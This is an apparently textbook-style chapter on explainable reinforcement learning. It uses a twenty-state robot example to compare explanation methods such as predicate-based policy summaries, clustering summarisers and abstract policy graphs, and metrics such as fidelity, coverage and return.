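# Extracting explanation models and defining features from learned policies and neural state classifiers

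## Policies, state classifiers and explanation models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent can meet. In current systems, the weights of a neural network usually encode this rule in a form nobody can read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to extract readable explanations from these policies and from networks that classify or score states.

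### A robot with twenty states

In this example, a robot works on a floor with two rows and five columns. Cells A1 to A5 form the top row and B1 to B5 the bottom row. Parts lie on a shelf at A1, and a workbench stands at B5. The robot starts at the bench with an empty gripper and has to fetch one part. It can move left, right, up or down, pick up a part, or put one down.

A state is everything the choice of action may depend on. Here it consists of the robot's cell and whether the robot is carrying a part, so there are 10 × 2 = 20 states. Putting the part down on the bench earns a reward of 20 and ends the episode. Every other action earns a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the robot where it was. The transition function gives the next state for each state and action. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, it would instead give a probability for each possible next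 state.

States, actions, transitions and rewards, together with a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards lying further in the future, make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a problem. (In the example γ is 1, so nothing shrinks.) Here is one policy for the robot, written as a state-action table with two states to a row:

| Cell | Gripper empty | Carrying a part |
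| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (shelf) | pick up | right |
| A2 | left | right |
| A3 | left | right |
| A4 | left | right |
| A5 | left | down |
| B1 | up | right |
| B2 | up | right |
| B3 | up | right |
| B4 | up | right |
| B5 (bench) | up | put down |

From the start the robot takes eleven actions at one point each and then delivers for 20. Its return, the total reward of the episode, is 9. The value function V gives the expected return from any state if the agent keeps following its policy: 9 at the start, 14 at the shelf with an empty gripper, 15 once the gripper holds the part. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

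Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. At the shelf with an empty gripper, picking up has a Q-value of 14. Moving right has a Q-value of 12, which is the 13 from A2 minus one point for the move. A Q-table holds a Q-value for every combination of state and action, 120 in this example.

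The state-action table is exact, and at this size it is also readable. If the robot now moves on a floor of 30 by 30 cells and has ten battery levels, the table has 18,000 rows. Adding one person who may stand in any cell raises that to 16.2 million. Every row is still correct, but nobody will discover by reading them that the robot heads for the charger when the battery is low. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Why?*, which they met when designing PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that lets people without training in the field question an agent. A policy may cover thousands of states, and users need a way to see regions of them at once.

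A neural network uses the same weights for every state to turn a list of numbers into one score per action, so it has no separate row for each state as a table does. You can recover a single row by feeding in one state and noting the action, but image inputs have too many possible states to list them all. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, explain agents that play Atari video games from four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers per state.

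### State classifiers

A state classifier is a function that assigns each state to a class. For example, "part within reach" is true in the two states at A1 and false in the other eighteen. In a real robot, the classifier might be a neural network that takes a camera image as input. Such a network needs explaining as much as any policy does, and the explanation has to identify which features of the state determine its output.

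Classifiers also supply words for explaining policies. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer people's questions about them. It uses yes/no classifiers that experts write and label with phrases. Without such phrases, people may be able to follow an explanation without knowing what it refers to. Qian and Zhao fitted a decision tree to a Ms. Pac-Man agent, and the tree first tests whether Feature 12 is at most 14173.283. A reader can follow every branch, but Feature 12 is one of 16 numbers that a network computes from the pixels, and it has no name. *ReShap* (2026) tested people's grasp of a similar tree with questions that used values like 6909.615 for Feature 2. Correct answers to such questions probably show that participants can follow a tree, but give little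 evidence that they know what the agent reacts to.

Researchers who look inside networks call state classifiers "concepts". The overview *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines a concept as a mapping from inputs to a set of values, for instance from chess positions to the number of rooks left. Researchers then ask whether the network computes this mapping internally.

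A value function is like a state classifier, but it gives each state a graded score instead of a class. Applying a threshold to the score turns the value function into a classifier. In the robot's world, V is at least 15 in exactly the ten states where the robot carries a part, so a threshold of 15 reproduces the classifier "carrying". Few real value functions will reproduce such a classifier exactly.

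### Explanation models and the questions people ask

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the term explanation model for "any interpretable approximation of the original model". They note that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a deep network has to be explained by a simpler model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formalizes this idea for a black box f, a candidate model T and a region A of the input space. T explains f on A if its error L(T, f, A) is close to the lowest that any candidate achieves and its complexity (such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree) is low. Because the definition applies only to A, a model can explain f there and be useless elsewhere.

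People then put queries to the explanation model. In the robot's world they look like this:

- "When do you pick up?" asks for a set of states. The answer is "at the shelf with an empty gripper", and a good explanation model gives it without listing rows.
- "What if you were already carrying a part?" changes the state and asks for the new action. At A1 it would be "right".
- "Why didn't you go right?" sets the chosen action against another one. The answer can name the feature that would have to differ (the gripper is empty), or compare outcomes (12 points against 14).
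- "What are you picking it up for?" asks which later event the action serves, in this case delivery at the bench. The state-action table holds no such information, and a Q-table holds only a number.

Papers differ in how they classify the questions users ask. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which deals with vehicles in traffic, treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a what-if question about the vehicle's own actions. It answers a plain "why" with both a mechanistic explanation (what caused the action) and a teleological one (what the action was for), since "why" can mean either. Mishra and colleagues chose "why", "why not" and "when", partly because earlier research had found that the first two were the most common questions people ask of intelligent systems. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), users talking to an explainer built on a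 language model mostly asked for clarification ("Why did the agent not consider feature X?") or posed what-if questions. A fixed printed summary cannot respond to such follow-up questions.

### One decision or a whole policy

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, explains one output at a time. Its explanation model is a sum, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the credit that feature i receives for that output. Applied to the robot at the shelf, SHAP would divide the credit for "pick up" between the robot's position and its empty gripper, but it would give no information about cell B3. This explanation is local, and answering a "when" query requires a global one, which covers the whole policy.

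Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. His search, which stops at 2024, found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. He suspects that the field inherited this pattern from research on classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain.

Within the first group he distinguishes two approaches. In 34 works, researchers fit a readable surrogate, most often a decision tree, to a trained, opaque policy. In 54, they train a policy that is readable from the start. The second count is slightly inflated, since according to the survey a dozen of those works had aims other than interpretability.

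The difference matters because a small model can imitate another policy poorly and still be a good policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compared the two routes on a 12 by 12 grid world. The VIPER algorithm trained a size-limited tree to imitate an optimal policy, and the tree used some of its few leaves on a part of the grid that the optimal policy often visits but the tree never reached. A tree optimised directly for its own return wasted no leaves there and performed better. But such a tree explains only its own behaviour, so someone who has to answer for a network already in use learns nothing about that network from it.

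Researchers have not settled on a single classification. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the same literature by whether a method identifies important features, important states or influential training data, or produces a readable model. Saulières puts Hayes and Shah's method under state clustering and PolicyExplainer under visual tools, although both answer questions about a policy.

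### Fidelity, coverage, size and return

Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study. Most of the evidence for explanation models therefore comes from metrics computed without human participants. Fidelity is how often the explanation model gives the same output as the original on a stated set of states. Coverage is the share of states for which it gives any output. Size matters because a model in a readable format can still be too large to follow. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) gives the example of a decision tree with a hundred levels. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses inference time and memory as proxies for how hard a policy would be for a person to work through. Return is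 the reward the explanation model accumulates when it acts in place of the policy.

Five rules can summarise the robot's policy table. When the robot is carrying a part, it puts the part down at B5, goes down at A5 and goes right anywhere else. When its gripper is empty, it goes up from the bottom row and left from the top row. These rules match the policy in 19 of 20 states. The exception is the shelf, where the policy picks up a part but the rules send the robot into the wall, and it stays there until the episode is stopped. The table below compares this model with three related models, all with full coverage, and each episode ends after at most 50 actions.

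| Explanation model | Rules | Fidelity over all 20 states | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five rules | 5 | 95% | −50 |
| The same, plus "at the shelf, empty: pick up" | 6 | 100% | 9 |
| Six rules, plus a wrong one: "carrying at B1: go up" | 7 | 95% | 9 |
| Six rules, plus a wrong one: "carrying at A1: go down" | 7 | 95% | 9 |

(Keeping only the three rules about carrying would give perfect fidelity with 50% coverage, and a robot that cannot start.)

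Three of the models have a fidelity of 95%, but one of those three never delivers a part. The error at B1 is harmless because the robot never carries a part through that cell. The last model delivers on time and earns the full return, but it takes the part along the bottom row, while the policy uses the top row. Return therefore cannot replace fidelity, because a model can earn the full return and still give the wrong route.

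The choice of states changes the figure too. Over the twelve states that the policy visits, the five rules score 92%. On the 50 steps they take themselves, they match the policy 5 times, or 10%. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) makes the general point that fitting an approximation guarantees its quality only on the distribution of inputs used for the fit.

Several groups have tried to measure which states are decisive. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical if acting at random there gives a much worse result than acting optimally, and found Q-values the more reliable way to compute this. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that learn from demonstrations. *CARL* (2025) studies an agent that searches the web to answer questions. In over half of the agent's states, resampling a single action made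 almost no difference to the outcome, while in around 10% the reward varied widely.

These measures would miss the problem with the robot's shelf, however. A Q-value is calculated for one deviation followed by a return to the policy, so hitting the wall once lowers it only from 14 to 13. The five rules fail because they repeat the mistake every time, which can be seen only by letting them choose the actions.

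Agreement and performance also diverge in real experiments. *CDT* (2020) fitted small trees to the choices of hand-written controllers. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, trees that matched 84 to 92% of the choices still earned the full 500 points; in LunarLander, a landing simulation, a tree with 72% accuracy averaged −55. The tasks differ, so accuracy alone cannot explain the contrast. Outside reinforcement learning, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a regression network but lost its advantage over simpler models.

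Cheng and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, to mean how much an agent's performance changes when researchers disturb the inputs or states that an explanation marks as important. When fidelity means agreement between a surrogate and the agent, a percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. *ReShap* reports agreement separately from return, and its results omit one kind of surrogate for two games because the agent took only one distinct action in the recorded play. In those games, a rule that always chose that action would have agreed with the agent 100% of the time. On the robot's table, the rule "always go right" reaches 40% agreement.

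## Answering questions about a policy with yes/no predicates

To answer "When do you pick up?", a system has to find the states in which the controller takes that action and describe them in a short sentence. Hayes and Shah's 2017 method (called Autonomous Policy Explanation, or APE, in later papers) does this using yes/no classifiers labelled with phrases, called predicates. The method needs only a record of what the controller did, not access to its internals, so it works on a Q-table, a neural network or ordinary program code.

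### From a log to a sentence

While the controller runs, APE logs each state and the action the controller chose there. Suppose the robot from the previous section has three predicates: "the gripper is empty" (E), "I am in the top row" (T) and "I am at the bench" (W). The log contains all 20 states, and a user asks "When do you go up?" APE answers in five steps:

1. It matches the question to the template "When do you [action]?" and fills the gap with the logged action "up".
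2. It searches the log for the states in which the robot went up. These are the five cells of the bottom row, B1 to B5, with an empty gripper.
3. It works out the predicate values in each of them. In B1 to B4, E is true and the other two are false. In B5, E and W are true and T is false. The five states have shrunk to two combinations.
4. It joins the combinations with "or" and shortens the result. (E and not T and not W) or (E and not T and W) becomes E and not T, because it makes no difference whether W is true.
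5. It puts the phrases into a sentence template: "I go up when the gripper is empty and I am not in the top row."

Hayes and Shah illustrate the fourth step with two predicates, C1 and C2. The long formula is (C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2). C2 is false on both sides of the "or", while C1 is true on one side and false on the other, so the formula reduces to "not C2".

For longer formulas they use the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which goes back to papers by W. V. Quine in 1952 and E. J. McCluskey in 1956. The algorithm writes each combination as a string of ones and zeros, here 10 and 00. It merges any two strings that differ in a single position and puts a dash there, so 10 and 00 become –0. When no more strings can be merged, it picks the smallest set of merged strings that covers all the original combinations. The shortened formula is true for the same combinations as the long one.

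APE answers two other kinds of question with the same parts. For "What do you do when Y?", it finds the logged states in which Y is true and collects the actions the controller took there. If Y is "the gripper is not empty", these actions are going right, going down and putting the part down. For "Why didn't you do X?", it reports how the predicate values of the state in question differ from those of the states where the controller does X. If the robot is at A3 with an empty gripper and the user asks why it didn't go up, the difference is T, since the robot is already in the top row. This answer gives a missing condition and doesn't compare outcomes.

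### Overstatement and understatement

A formula can be exact for combinations of predicate values and still be wrong for states, because states with the same combination may have different actions. Suppose the user asks when the robot goes right. It goes right in eight states, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, all with a part in the gripper. At A5, directly above the bench, it goes down. The three predicates have the same values at A5 as at A1 to A4, so APE has to treat all five states alike.

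If APE includes the five cells, the answer is "when the gripper is not empty and I am not at the bench", which covers nine states, including one false positive, A5. If APE leaves them out, the answer covers only B1 to B4, four of the eight correct states, and the other four are false negatives. A fourth predicate, "I am directly above the bench", would remove the conflict, but you would have to know that it was missing. An expert who understands the task chooses distinctions that matter in it, so a good description depends on the expert as well as the log. A predicate can also misclassify a state, and later work on user-defined concepts handles this by estimating each classifier's error rate.

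How much an overstatement matters depends on what the answer is for. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes a person looking for the way out of a burning building. The fire occupies two cells of the central hallway, and no predicate matches exactly those cells, so a search for an exact description fails. Telling the person that the central hallway is on fire exaggerates the fire's extent but still directs them to a safe exit. Someone debugging a robot needs to know the exceptions that an overstatement leaves out, because one of them may be the fault they are looking for.

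### The cost of an exact formula

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm slows down sharply as the number of predicates grows. Each predicate can be true, false, or absent in a term, so n predicates allow up to 3ⁿ different terms. That is 729 for six predicates, 59,049 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Tabrez and colleagues put the time for ten predicates at 60 to 120 seconds.

They replaced the algorithm with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. Each predicate j has a variable xⱼ, which is 1 if the description uses the predicate and 0 if not. The solver minimises

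Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L · Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every state i that the description has to cover. Here cⱼ is the cost of using predicate j, for instance the length of its phrase, and uᵢⱼ is 1 if the predicate is true in state i. The second sum concerns the route that the listener ought to take: vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true at step k of that route, and L is a large penalty. Under the constraint no target state can go missing, so the solution never understates. It may overstate at no cost, as long as it doesn't declare the right route dangerous.

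With nearly 10,000 predicates, the solver needed less than 50 seconds, and the time grew linearly. The comparison with Quine-McCluskey is uneven, as Tabrez and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they compute the predicate values beforehand and accept inexact descriptions. Their program also joins predicates only with "or", so a conjunction such as "in the hallway and carrying an extinguisher" must already be in the list as a composite predicate. There can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 of these for n basic predicates, so some of the exponential growth has moved from the algorithm into its input.

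### When every combination occurs

APE has a second problem, which unlimited computing power would not fix. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues measured it in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (January 2026). They ran APE on trained agents in three standard test environments and in a telecom simulator, where agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations to improve phone reception. APE produced no explanation for two of the standard environments, CartPole and MountainCar (in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley).

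The cause was that one or more actions had occurred with every possible combination of predicate values. Suppose the robot's only predicates are "I am in the top row" and "I am in one of the first two columns", and it goes right at least once in each of the four possible combinations. The formula for "right" is then always true, so shortening it leaves no condition to state. APE records whether an action occurred with a combination but not how often, so a single unusual step counts as much as a thousand typical ones.

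A CartPole state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, all continuous numbers. A good controller weighs them against each other. If the pole leans slightly to the right but is swinging fast to the left, the cart may have to move left. Predicates that only separate low values from high ones blur such differences. Terra and colleagues gave each feature one predicate with two levels, low and high. This makes only 16 combinations in CartPole and four in MountainCar, so it is not surprising that all of them appeared in 10,000 logged steps. The failure therefore depends on the predicates as well as the method. Finer predicates might avoid it, but the computation Quine-McCluskey needs grows exponentially as they are added.

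### Clusters and automatic thresholds

Terra and colleagues replaced the exact formula with a summary of the frequent cases. Their clustering-based summariser, or CBS, takes the logged states for one action and converts each feature to a level such as "low" or "high". It then groups similar states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Within each group, it ranks the combinations of levels by frequency and keeps the most common ones until they make up a chosen share θ of the group. A feature enters the group's condition only if it has the same level in all the kept combinations.

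Suppose a group of 100 states is described by three features. The combination (high, low, high) occurs 60 times, (high, low, low) 25 times and (low, low, low) 15 times. The first two make up 85% of the group, so with θ at 70%, CBS drops the third. The remaining combinations agree on the first two features and differ on the third, which gives the condition "feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low". With θ at 100%, CBS would keep the third combination, and the condition would be only "feature 2 is low".

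The complete answer joins the conditions of all groups with "or". In the telecom task, the answer to "When will you uptilt?" starts with a condition on five features (frequency 19.31%), then a second condition (4.22%), and so on. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, but the wording of the answer comes from a fixed template.

Someone still has to choose the thresholds that separate "low" from "high". An expert can set them, or one can split the data at the median, but the median often divides a dense cluster of similar states. Terra and colleagues instead train a small decision tree for each feature to predict the action from that feature alone, and use the tree's split values as thresholds. Because each tree uses only one feature, this method can miss a threshold that matters only in combination with another feature.

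These thresholds may also conflict with how experts use the words. The telecom agents use a measure of signal quality called SINR. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls SINR high when it exceeds 13 decibels. If many logged states lie close to 13, a threshold of 10 may separate the actions better. An engineer who reads "SINR is high" in the explanation would then need to know that this includes values she would not call high.

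### Turning the text back into rules

Readers of such an explanation may assume that the action follows whenever a condition holds. To test that assumption, Terra and colleagues convert the conditions into rules and use them to choose actions. Since one condition can appear under several actions, each condition-action pair needs a weight. In each state, they add up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, they use the nearest one.

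They compared four weights. N_ca is the number of logged states in which condition c holds and the agent takes action a, N_a the number in which it takes action a, N_c the number in which condition c holds, and N_total the number of all logged states:

- w₁ = N_ca / N_a
- w₂ = N_ca / N_c
- w₃ = N_ca / N_total
- w₄ = w₁ · w₃

The paper prints the same formula for w₂ as for w₁, which must be a mistake, since the two weights give different accuracies (68.3% for w₂ and 60.3% for w₁). The text describes w₂ as the percentage of an action taken under the same condition, which is N_ca / N_c.

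The difference between w₁ and w₂ matters when some actions are rare. Suppose a condition holds in 100 states, and the agent tilts the antenna up in 80 of them and leaves it alone in 20. Over the whole log, it tilts the antenna up 1,000 times and leaves it alone 40 times. Then w₁ is 0.08 for tilting up and 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the rules would give "leave it alone", which the agent did in only a fifth of these states. With w₂, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the rules would give "tilt up". Terra and colleagues used w₂ in their later experiments.

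### Agreement without return

The table gives their comparison of APE and CBS with the same two-level predicates. The figures are averages over settings such as different weights and thresholds. Accuracy is the share of logged actions that the rules reproduce, which the previous section called fidelity. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it appears to weight every action equally, so it drops when the rules do poorly on a rare one. Length is the number of conditions. Return is a percentage of the largest absolute value in the same environment, which need not be the original agent's score.

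| Environment | Method | Accuracy | F1 | Length | Coverage | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | APE | none | none | none | none | none |
| CartPole | CBS | 73.2% | 72.3% | 13.6 | 98.3% | 17.4% |
| LunarLander | APE | 42.8% | 35.1% | 56.9 | 100% | −69.2% |
| LunarLander | CBS | 41.4% | 28.9% | 24.4 | 82.8% | −35.2% |
| MountainCar | APE | none | none | none | none | none |
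| MountainCar | CBS | 75.1% | 54.0% | 7.6 | 98.5% | −83.3% |
| Antenna tilt | APE | 72.0% | 60.2% | 16.8 | 100% | not measured here |
| Antenna tilt | CBS | 72.6% | 52.4% | 17.9 | 96.9% | not measured here |

In CartPole, the CBS rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions but earned only about 17% of the best return. CartPole has two actions, so always choosing the agent's more common action would match at least 50%. The small trees in *CDT* agreed with their controllers more often and earned full points in the same task. Terra and colleagues attribute the CBS rules' poor return to a few mistakes in critical states. Once the pole has started to tip, a wrong push can end the episode.

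Better agreement did not reliably bring a better return either. In CartPole, thresholds from decision trees raised accuracy from 72.4% to 74.0% compared with medians, but the return fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. In a later test in the antenna simulator, rules that matched 80% of the actions earned 10.10 points, while simpler rules that matched 70% earned 10.88 and the original agent earned 11.08. The simpler rules would be a better replacement for the network, but the rules that matched more actions are a better guide to what it does.

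The table also shows that clustering doesn't make explanations more faithful. Where APE works, it has higher F1 and coverage than CBS. But CBS gives an answer in all four environments, and its answer in LunarLander is less than half as long as APE's. Fidelity improved more when Terra and colleagues used five levels per feature instead of two. Average accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.2% and F1 from 59.1% to 75.1%, while the number of conditions grew from about 15 to 20. The best results were in MountainCar, where the rules with five levels and thresholds adjusted to increase F1 matched 93.7% of the actions and reached the goal in some episodes.

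Increasing coverage can also reduce fidelity. When θ rose from 70% to 100%, the rules covered every logged state, but average F1 fell from 54.4% to 42.6%. Including the rare combinations that CBS had left out made its conditions too vague.

### The same questions for teams

The number of predicates grows with the number of agents. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended the three questions to teams with one joint policy. Their example is a rescue mission with a drone and two ground vehicles. Six predicates per robot make 18 yes/no variables, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million.

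Adapting APE directly also produced misleading answers. Asked when the drone rescues the victim, the system answered that the drone does so when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle doesn't detect the fire, or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue. The answer also leaves out what the user needs to know, which is that the drone can't rescue anyone without a ground vehicle.

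Boggess and colleagues therefore filter the variables before they shorten the formula. They keep only the robots and predicates relevant to the task, which here leaves two predicates for each of three robots, or six variables. They also count a state as a rescue only if the drone and a ground vehicle act together. With four robots in the rescue task, the direct adaptation had not answered the "when" question after an hour, while the filtered version answered it in 31 milliseconds. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered version took about four seconds. In a study with 116 participants, people answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones.

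The filter, however, relies on domain knowledge about the task, not the policy. If the drone had learned in training to rescue victims only when no fire is in sight, the filter would remove the predicate that could reveal this quirk. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) also points out that the answers look like explanations of particular events but describe likely paths under the policy, not one actual run.

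In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) turned to teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The robots have no common clock, so one can't always tell from the logs which of two tasks came first. If agent 2 completes task A and then works with agent 4 on task C, A came before C. But if agent 1 completes task B alone, B may have come before or after either of them.

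For each run, they draw a diagram with tasks as nodes and arrows for the known order. (Other researchers use predicates to label the nodes in graphs of a single agent's states.) If a task has no path to or from C, its order relative to C is uncertain. The system treats such a task as possibly necessary, shortens the formula with Quine-McCluskey as before, and words the uncertain conditions differently. In the example, task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do C, and task B may need to be. "Why not" answers also separate certain from uncertain conditions. The "what" question becomes "What do the agents do after task C?", and the answer lists the tasks that certainly follow separately from those that might.

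The comparison baseline applied APE to each agent separately and merged the answers. In a rescue task with nine agents, it listed 54 conditions for a "when" question, while the new method listed nine certain and two uncertain ones. For a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the new method listed no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, compared with the baseline's 267 conditions. Although shorter, a list of 153 conditions that may be necessary gives an operator little guidance.

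The preprint *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study with 21 participants in which people answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations than with the baseline, for all three kinds of question. The design of the questions may have contributed to this difference. In the examples shown, participants could answer "maybe" or had to select every task that could come next. The baseline lists only conditions and tasks that are certain, so it gave them little basis for either answer.

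## Graphs of abstract states

Predicates can describe when an agent acts, but not what it does afterwards. For example, "I pick up a part when I am at the shelf with an empty gripper" does not specify whether the robot then carries the part to the bench. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the Abstract Policy Graph, which shows the order of events. Each node is an abstract state, a group of states that the agent treats alike. Each arrow is labeled with the probability that the agent's next action takes it from the first group to the second.

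### From transitions to a graph

Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, needs the policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It groups states by binary features, so users have to convert a feature such as speed into yes/no features first. The policy itself can go on using the original numbers. The algorithm has six steps:

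1. It discards every transition whose action differs from the one the policy would now choose. Users can therefore supply old training data, from a time when the agent still behaved differently.
2. It sorts the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. In each group, it calculates how important each feature is for the value function.
4. It finds the feature with the highest importance in any group and splits that group in two, according to whether the feature is 0 or 1.
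5. It recalculates the importances in the two new groups and goes on splitting until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
6. For each group, it counts what share of the transitions leads to each other group. These shares become the probabilities on the arrows. Transitions that end the episode lead to an extra node.

The importance measure is called FIRM (Feature Importance Ranking Measure). For a binary feature the formula is

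I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the group's states where the feature is 0 and 1, respectively, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states with each setting. The sign shows which setting has the higher average value, and the algorithm ignores it when it looks for the most important feature.

Suppose a group has four equally frequent states, all with the same action:

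| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

For feature 1, q₀ is 10 and q₁ is 3. Both shares are 0.5, so the importance is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. For feature 2, q₀ is 6 and q₁ is 7, so the importance is −0.5. APG Gen therefore splits on feature 1. After the split, feature 2 has an importance of 0 in the group with the values 10 and 10, and −1 in the group with the values 2 and 4, which is twice its magnitude before the split.

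The value of ε determines whether the algorithm splits this last group. Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in their test world. They reason that once all importances are below ε, changing a feature should not change the value by more than ε. With ε at 1, the algorithm would leave the values 2 and 4 together, although changing feature 2 there changes the value by 2. The square root is never larger than 0.5, so a difference of 2ε can remain even in an evenly divided group, and a larger one can remain in an unevenly divided group.

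The splits also describe the groups. If the algorithm reached a group by splitting on features 2 and 3, the action and the values of those two features determine which recorded states belong to it. Topin and Veloso use these splits to explain single decisions. They treat the features on the path to a state's group as relevant and the agent as oblivious to the rest.

### Where the importance measure fails

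That account does not always hold. The two counterexamples below follow from the formula and from the robot's values in the first section, and are not in Topin and Veloso's paper.

Suppose instead that the same four states have a value of 10 when the two features agree and 0 when they differ. For each feature, q₀ and q₁ are both 5, so both importances are 0 and APG Gen doesn't split, even though changing either feature always changes the value by 10. Splitting on feature 1 would give feature 2 an importance of 5 in one half and −5 in the other, but the algorithm doesn't make that first split because it looks only one split ahead. This failure occurs only among states with the same action, because the algorithm has already separated states with different actions.

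States of equal value can also have different futures. When the robot carries a part, the states at A3 and B2 both have value 17, and the robot goes right from both. From A3 it goes right twice and then down, while from B2 it goes right three times. In both cases it then puts the part down. The value function alone cannot distinguish these two states, although their third actions differ.

Topin and Veloso's own definition would separate A3 and B2, because it requires states in a group to lead to roughly the same distribution of actions at every future step. Applying that definition requires an expectation over all future states, so they substitute the value function, which is usually available after training. They say other measures could be used instead. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter condition, which requires grouped states to have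 nearly identical Q-values for every action. Going down is worth 17 points at A3 and 16 at B2, where the agent hits a wall, so a tolerance below 1 would keep the two states apart.

### The Markov assumption

The robot also shows what happens when the features are too coarse. Suppose APG Gen receives one transition from each of the 20 states, the three predicates from the previous section (empty gripper, top row, at the bench) and a threshold of 2. No importance exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm stops with one group per action:

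| Node | States | Next node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | B1 to B5, gripper empty | left 80%, pick up 20% |
| Left | A2 to A5, gripper empty | left 75%, pick up 25% |
| Pick up | A1, gripper empty | right 100% |
| Right | A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, carrying | right 75%, down 12.5%, put down 12.5% |
| Down | A5, carrying | put down 100% |
| Put down | B5, carrying | end 100% |

The graph summarizes the job well, showing at a glance that the robot fetches a part and then takes it to the bench. Predicting several steps, however, requires multiplying the probabilities along the arrows. This relies on the Markov assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, not on where in the group the agent is or how it got there.

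This assumption is false for the robot. From the bench it always goes up once, left four times and then picks up a part, but the graph gives that sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 8%. The graph also gives a 20% chance that the robot reaches the shelf directly from the bench by going up, which is impossible. The transitions are deterministic, and the uncertainty comes entirely from averaging over cells that have the same values for all three predicates.

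The graph also depends on which routes the log contains. If the log contained only the robot's usual route, the arrow from "right" to "put down" would disappear, because on that route the robot always goes down first. A reader might then conclude that the robot can't deliver along the bottom row. *StructRL* (2026), which uses similar graphs for learning rather than explanation, distinguishes merging states that have different successors from missing a transition that exists ("unknown is not impossible").

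### Tests in PrereqWorld

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen in PrereqWorld, an artificial production task they designed. The agent has to make a certain item. Some items require others as parts, and making an item usually uses up its parts. If item 1 needs items 3 and 4, and item 3 needs item 4, the best order starting with no items is 4, 3, 4, 1. A state records which items the agent has, so m items give 2ᵐ states. In another setting, parts survive with some probability, which makes the world random.

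In an example with eight items, one node contained all the states in which items 2 and 3 were present, and the agent's action there was to make item 1. This matches the rules of that world, where item 1 needs exactly those two parts. A supervisor could check a policy this way.

For worlds with 15 items (32,768 states), they measured how often the graph correctly classified a feature as important or unimportant in a given state. With transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, over 93% of the classifications were correct, and with 80% of the states, 98.7% were. They attribute the remaining errors to the greedy order of the splits. They give no baseline, and if most features are unimportant in most states, classifying every feature as unimportant would also give high accuracy.

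Topin and Veloso then used the graphs to predict the agent's action several steps ahead. In deterministic worlds the predictions were consistently correct. This doesn't contradict the robot example, where the predicates couldn't split the states any further, because PrereqWorld's features describe each state completely and the algorithm can keep splitting. In random worlds accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps but never dropped suddenly, which they take as evidence that the Markov assumption is reasonable.

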